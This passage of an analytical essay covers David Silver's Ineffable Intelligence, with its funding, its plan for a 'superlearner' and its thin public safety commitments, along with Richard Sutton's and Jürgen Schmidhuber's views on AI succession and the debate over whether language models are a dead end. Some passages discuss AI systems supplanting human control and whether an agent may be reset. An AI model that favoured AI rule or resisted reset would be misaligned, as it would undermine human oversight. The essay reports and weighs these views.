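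Silver has led much of the work showing what reinforcement learning can do at scale. According to the Royal Society's *Professor David Silver FRS*, he co-led the project that trained a program to play Atari games directly from pixels, led AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and co-led AlphaStar. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set up Ineffable in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind.

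In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, less than 2% of the round but as much as Keen announced raising from all its investors in 2022. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, also lists Google, Nvidia and the Wellcome Trust among the backers.

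Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the large funding round for Silver's company. Sequoia's Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin wrote the firm's announcement about Silver and also questioned Sutton and Javed about Oak Lab, so they have heard both Sutton and Silver argue for learning from experience. Sequoia was discussing an investment in Oak Lab when Lin asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant.

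### A "superlearner" without human data

Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe Silver's planned "superlearner" as a system that would discover everything, from basic motor skills to new branches of mathematics, through its own actions "in a world built to teach it". It would learn without pre-training on human text or imitating anyone.

Their best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself. Huang and Lin write that removing human games raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player would expect to win only about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind had also improved the program's design. AlphaGo Master, which combined the improved design with human games and some hand-designed features, reached about 4,860. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so giving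 up human knowledge did make the program stronger, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement.

Go is also unusually easy to learn without human data, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and every game ends with a clear result. A simulated physical world contains only the physics that engineers put into it, so an agent could not learn there which laws hold in the real world. A single agent would also have little reason to invent language. A group might have more reason to, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who runs Ineffable's science team, previously studied agents that learned to cooperate and compete. But the group would probably invent its own language and would have to learn a human language before it could explain its discoveries to people.

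Mathematics is more promising because a program can check every attempted proof. Even there, DeepMind's AlphaProof started from human proofs, so Silver's new company is attempting something harder than his old team achieved.

Silver and Sutton are both trying to do without human data, but in very different ways. Javed's objection to simulators applies to Ineffable if its agents learn mostly in worlds that people have built. Oak Lab wants a mind that runs on 20 watts, while Ineffable wants large numbers of Nvidia's newest chips, which Google Cloud will supply under a deal dated 16 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

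Ineffable may also automate part of its research. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) mentions DiscoRL, an AI system that discovered reinforcement learning algorithms better than any humans had designed. Kahn thinks Ineffable's hiring of Junhyuk Oh, an early researcher in this area, suggests it will use such methods to speed up its work. Using them would weaken Sutton's contrast between replication and design, because the designers of an AI that discovered its own learning rules might not understand even those rules.

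### What Ineffable says about safety

Silver told one of his investors that Ineffable "should be representing the best of humanity, for humanity", according to Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*. Index says it pressed him hard on governance before investing and liked his answers, but it doesn't say what they were. Lightspeed, in a section headed "Building this, safely", praises Silver for thinking carefully about the effects of his work but names no policy, safety team or outside tester. Both firms profit if Ineffable does well, so their praise is weaker evidence than a published commitment from the company would be.

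None of the six cofounders has a safety role. Their jobs cover reinforcement learning, science, research engineering, computing infrastructure, fundraising and operations, and "mission acceleration". Other employees may work on safety. If none do, the company, which has over a billion dollars, can't blame a lack of money as Keen could.

*UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, a UK government press release, justifies the investment by possible breakthroughs in science and medicine and by the benefits of keeping the company in Britain. The government could also have set safety conditions, but the press release mentions none, though investment contracts often contain terms that a press release leaves out. Sovereign AI (2026), the government's investment fund, also offers the start-ups it backs access to national supercomputers and help with visas. The government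 could use these benefits to bargain for outside testing later.

Ineffable is large enough that laws that wouldn't cover Oak Lab could apply to it. The American threshold is 10^26 operations, which would cost roughly $140 million, or about an eighth of Ineffable's seed money. If a state's law covered its model, Ineffable would have to make basic disclosures and report incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million, and it doesn't yet have a product. The EU's safety duties would apply much sooner, at 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million.

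### Whether a founder's views make a visible difference

Silver hasn't endorsed succession in any of these statements. When he calls the move from human data to experience "inevitable", he is predicting how AI will be trained, whereas Sutton uses the word about who will lead the world. Silver's phrase "for humanity" suggests that he wants people to benefit from superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether they would remain in charge. His signing of the extinction statement doesn't settle the question either, because a person can want humanity to survive and still accept rule by AI, as Teslo's acquaintance did.

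His signature does separate him from Sutton, who says the "doomers" are out of line. If a founder's attitude to AI risk strongly affected how a company behaved, Ineffable should by now look more careful than Oak Lab. Ineffable's supporters talk about responsibility more than Oak Lab's founders do, but this has not yet led to any known policy or outside test.

This comparison is weak because it involves only two companies, both less than about a year old, and Ineffable has far more money and more outside investors to reassure. Silver also signed in 2023 as an employee of Google DeepMind, alongside his chief executive, so his signature may be weaker evidence of his views than a founder's would be. The comparison will be more useful when each company has a capable agent. Silver would then have to decide whether to let outsiders test a system that might discover things its makers don't understand,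 and Sutton would have to decide whether an owner may reset an agent that he regards as a citizen.

### Prizes, conferences and governments

The Turing Award gave Sutton a bigger audience for his opinions. He was honoured for reinforcement learning, but reporters also asked him about AI safety, and he used his first large lecture after the award to talk about the age of design. The award also publicised the opposing attitude to risk of his research partner, Barto, who told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice.

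Sutton has also been a regular guest in Shanghai. His 2023 talk for the World AI Conference was about succession. In July 2026 he returned to give a keynote on developing superintelligence from experience. Hu's report of the keynote is almost entirely about his OaK research and doesn't mention who he expects to be in charge once superintelligence exists.

Schmidhuber has a more official position, as he now co-chairs KAUST's centre for generative AI and directs IDSIA. These posts let him influence which projects get money and which young researchers get jobs. According to his standard biography, he also advises various governments on AI strategy, but it doesn't name them or describe his advice.

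The clearest effects on governments concern research. Beijing's authorities helped Openmind's partner to open the robot kindergarten. The British government backed Ineffable because its systems would "learn through experience", the central idea of Silver and Sutton's joint paper. In both cases officials put resources into the method, and their stated reasons were unrelated to AI succession. Evidence that Sutton's or Schmidhuber's views on succession had changed a policy would be something like a minister citing them or a laboratory altering a rule in response.

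Their effect on public opinion is even harder to measure. Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises in front of a large audience, and some listeners may have done the same. But Larry Page and people at large laboratories have expressed similar views, and they are not known to have got them from Sutton or Schmidhuber. Laboratories also ignored the 2023 pause letter that Schmidhuber dismissed, but they had strong commercial reasons to continue regardless of what he said. Many of the two men's most famous colleagues have argued the opposite, most recently in the October 2026 call for a global body to contain AI.

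### Are language models a dead end?

Sutton's criticism of language models has probably reached more people than his argument for succession, and it is easier to test. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, he argues that real intelligence needs agents that learn continually, plan with models of the world and learn how to generalise. He says current systems get their knowledge at design time. In June 2026 he made the narrower claim that generative AI trained by supervised learning cannot make novel discoveries.

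The narrower claim has a sensible basis. Supervised learning rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so a model that produced a correct proof no human had thought of would get no credit for being right. But a model that learns from imitation can still combine what it has learned in a new way, as a student who has only read textbooks can sometimes prove a new theorem.

The events of autumn 2026 seem at first to contradict the claim. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard puzzles. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the problem, considered the proof's construction completely new. Ten days later an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT without human input,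 as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Most experts had believed no such algorithm existed.

These successes were part of a wave of AI results in mathematics. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months during this wave. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the systems were doing much more than searching for counterexamples.

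Sutton can reply that these systems didn't learn by supervised learning alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both use reinforcement learning to train their models to reason, and mathematics suits it well because a computer can check a proof. If that training was essential, the results are a major success for his field. Taken literally, his June claim is not refuted by these results. But read that way, it is a poor criticism of the industry, because all the frontier laboratories now add reinforcement learning and the claim applies to none of their leading models.

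Reinforcement learning may not even supply the new ideas. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that it made language models much more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the original models did as well or better when allowed very many tries. A model with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt has about a 95% chance of finding one in 300 independent attempts, given a program to check them. Reinforcement learning would then mostly reduce the number of attempts needed. The models in that study were far weaker than those of autumn 2026, so the findings may not apply to newer models.

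Sutton could fairly say that the checking makes this a discovery, since he describes his own continual backpropagation as "generate and test". That is a good account of how novelty arises, but it also means that a model trained entirely on human writing can do the generating, which is more than his criticism allows.

The broader claim that language models are a dead end has held up less well, at least in mathematics, where they have led to several of the hardest results. The models that solved these problems began by learning from human text, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they needed weights that change during use. Sutton expected experience to replace human data, but so far the most successful systems have combined the two.

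Sutton may still be right about other kinds of work. His wider complaint is that current models can't learn continually, which could matter much more for a household robot than for mathematics. A mathematical problem stays the same while the model works on it, and a proof checker immediately and reliably shows whether a proof is correct, but a household robot's surroundings change and it has no equivalent checker.

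Ineffable should provide a more direct test of the case against human data, because it has enough money to try training without such data at scale. Language models have already shown that human text is useful, but if Ineffable's superlearner proved an important theorem without having read a human proof, Sutton would have strong evidence that human text is unnecessary.
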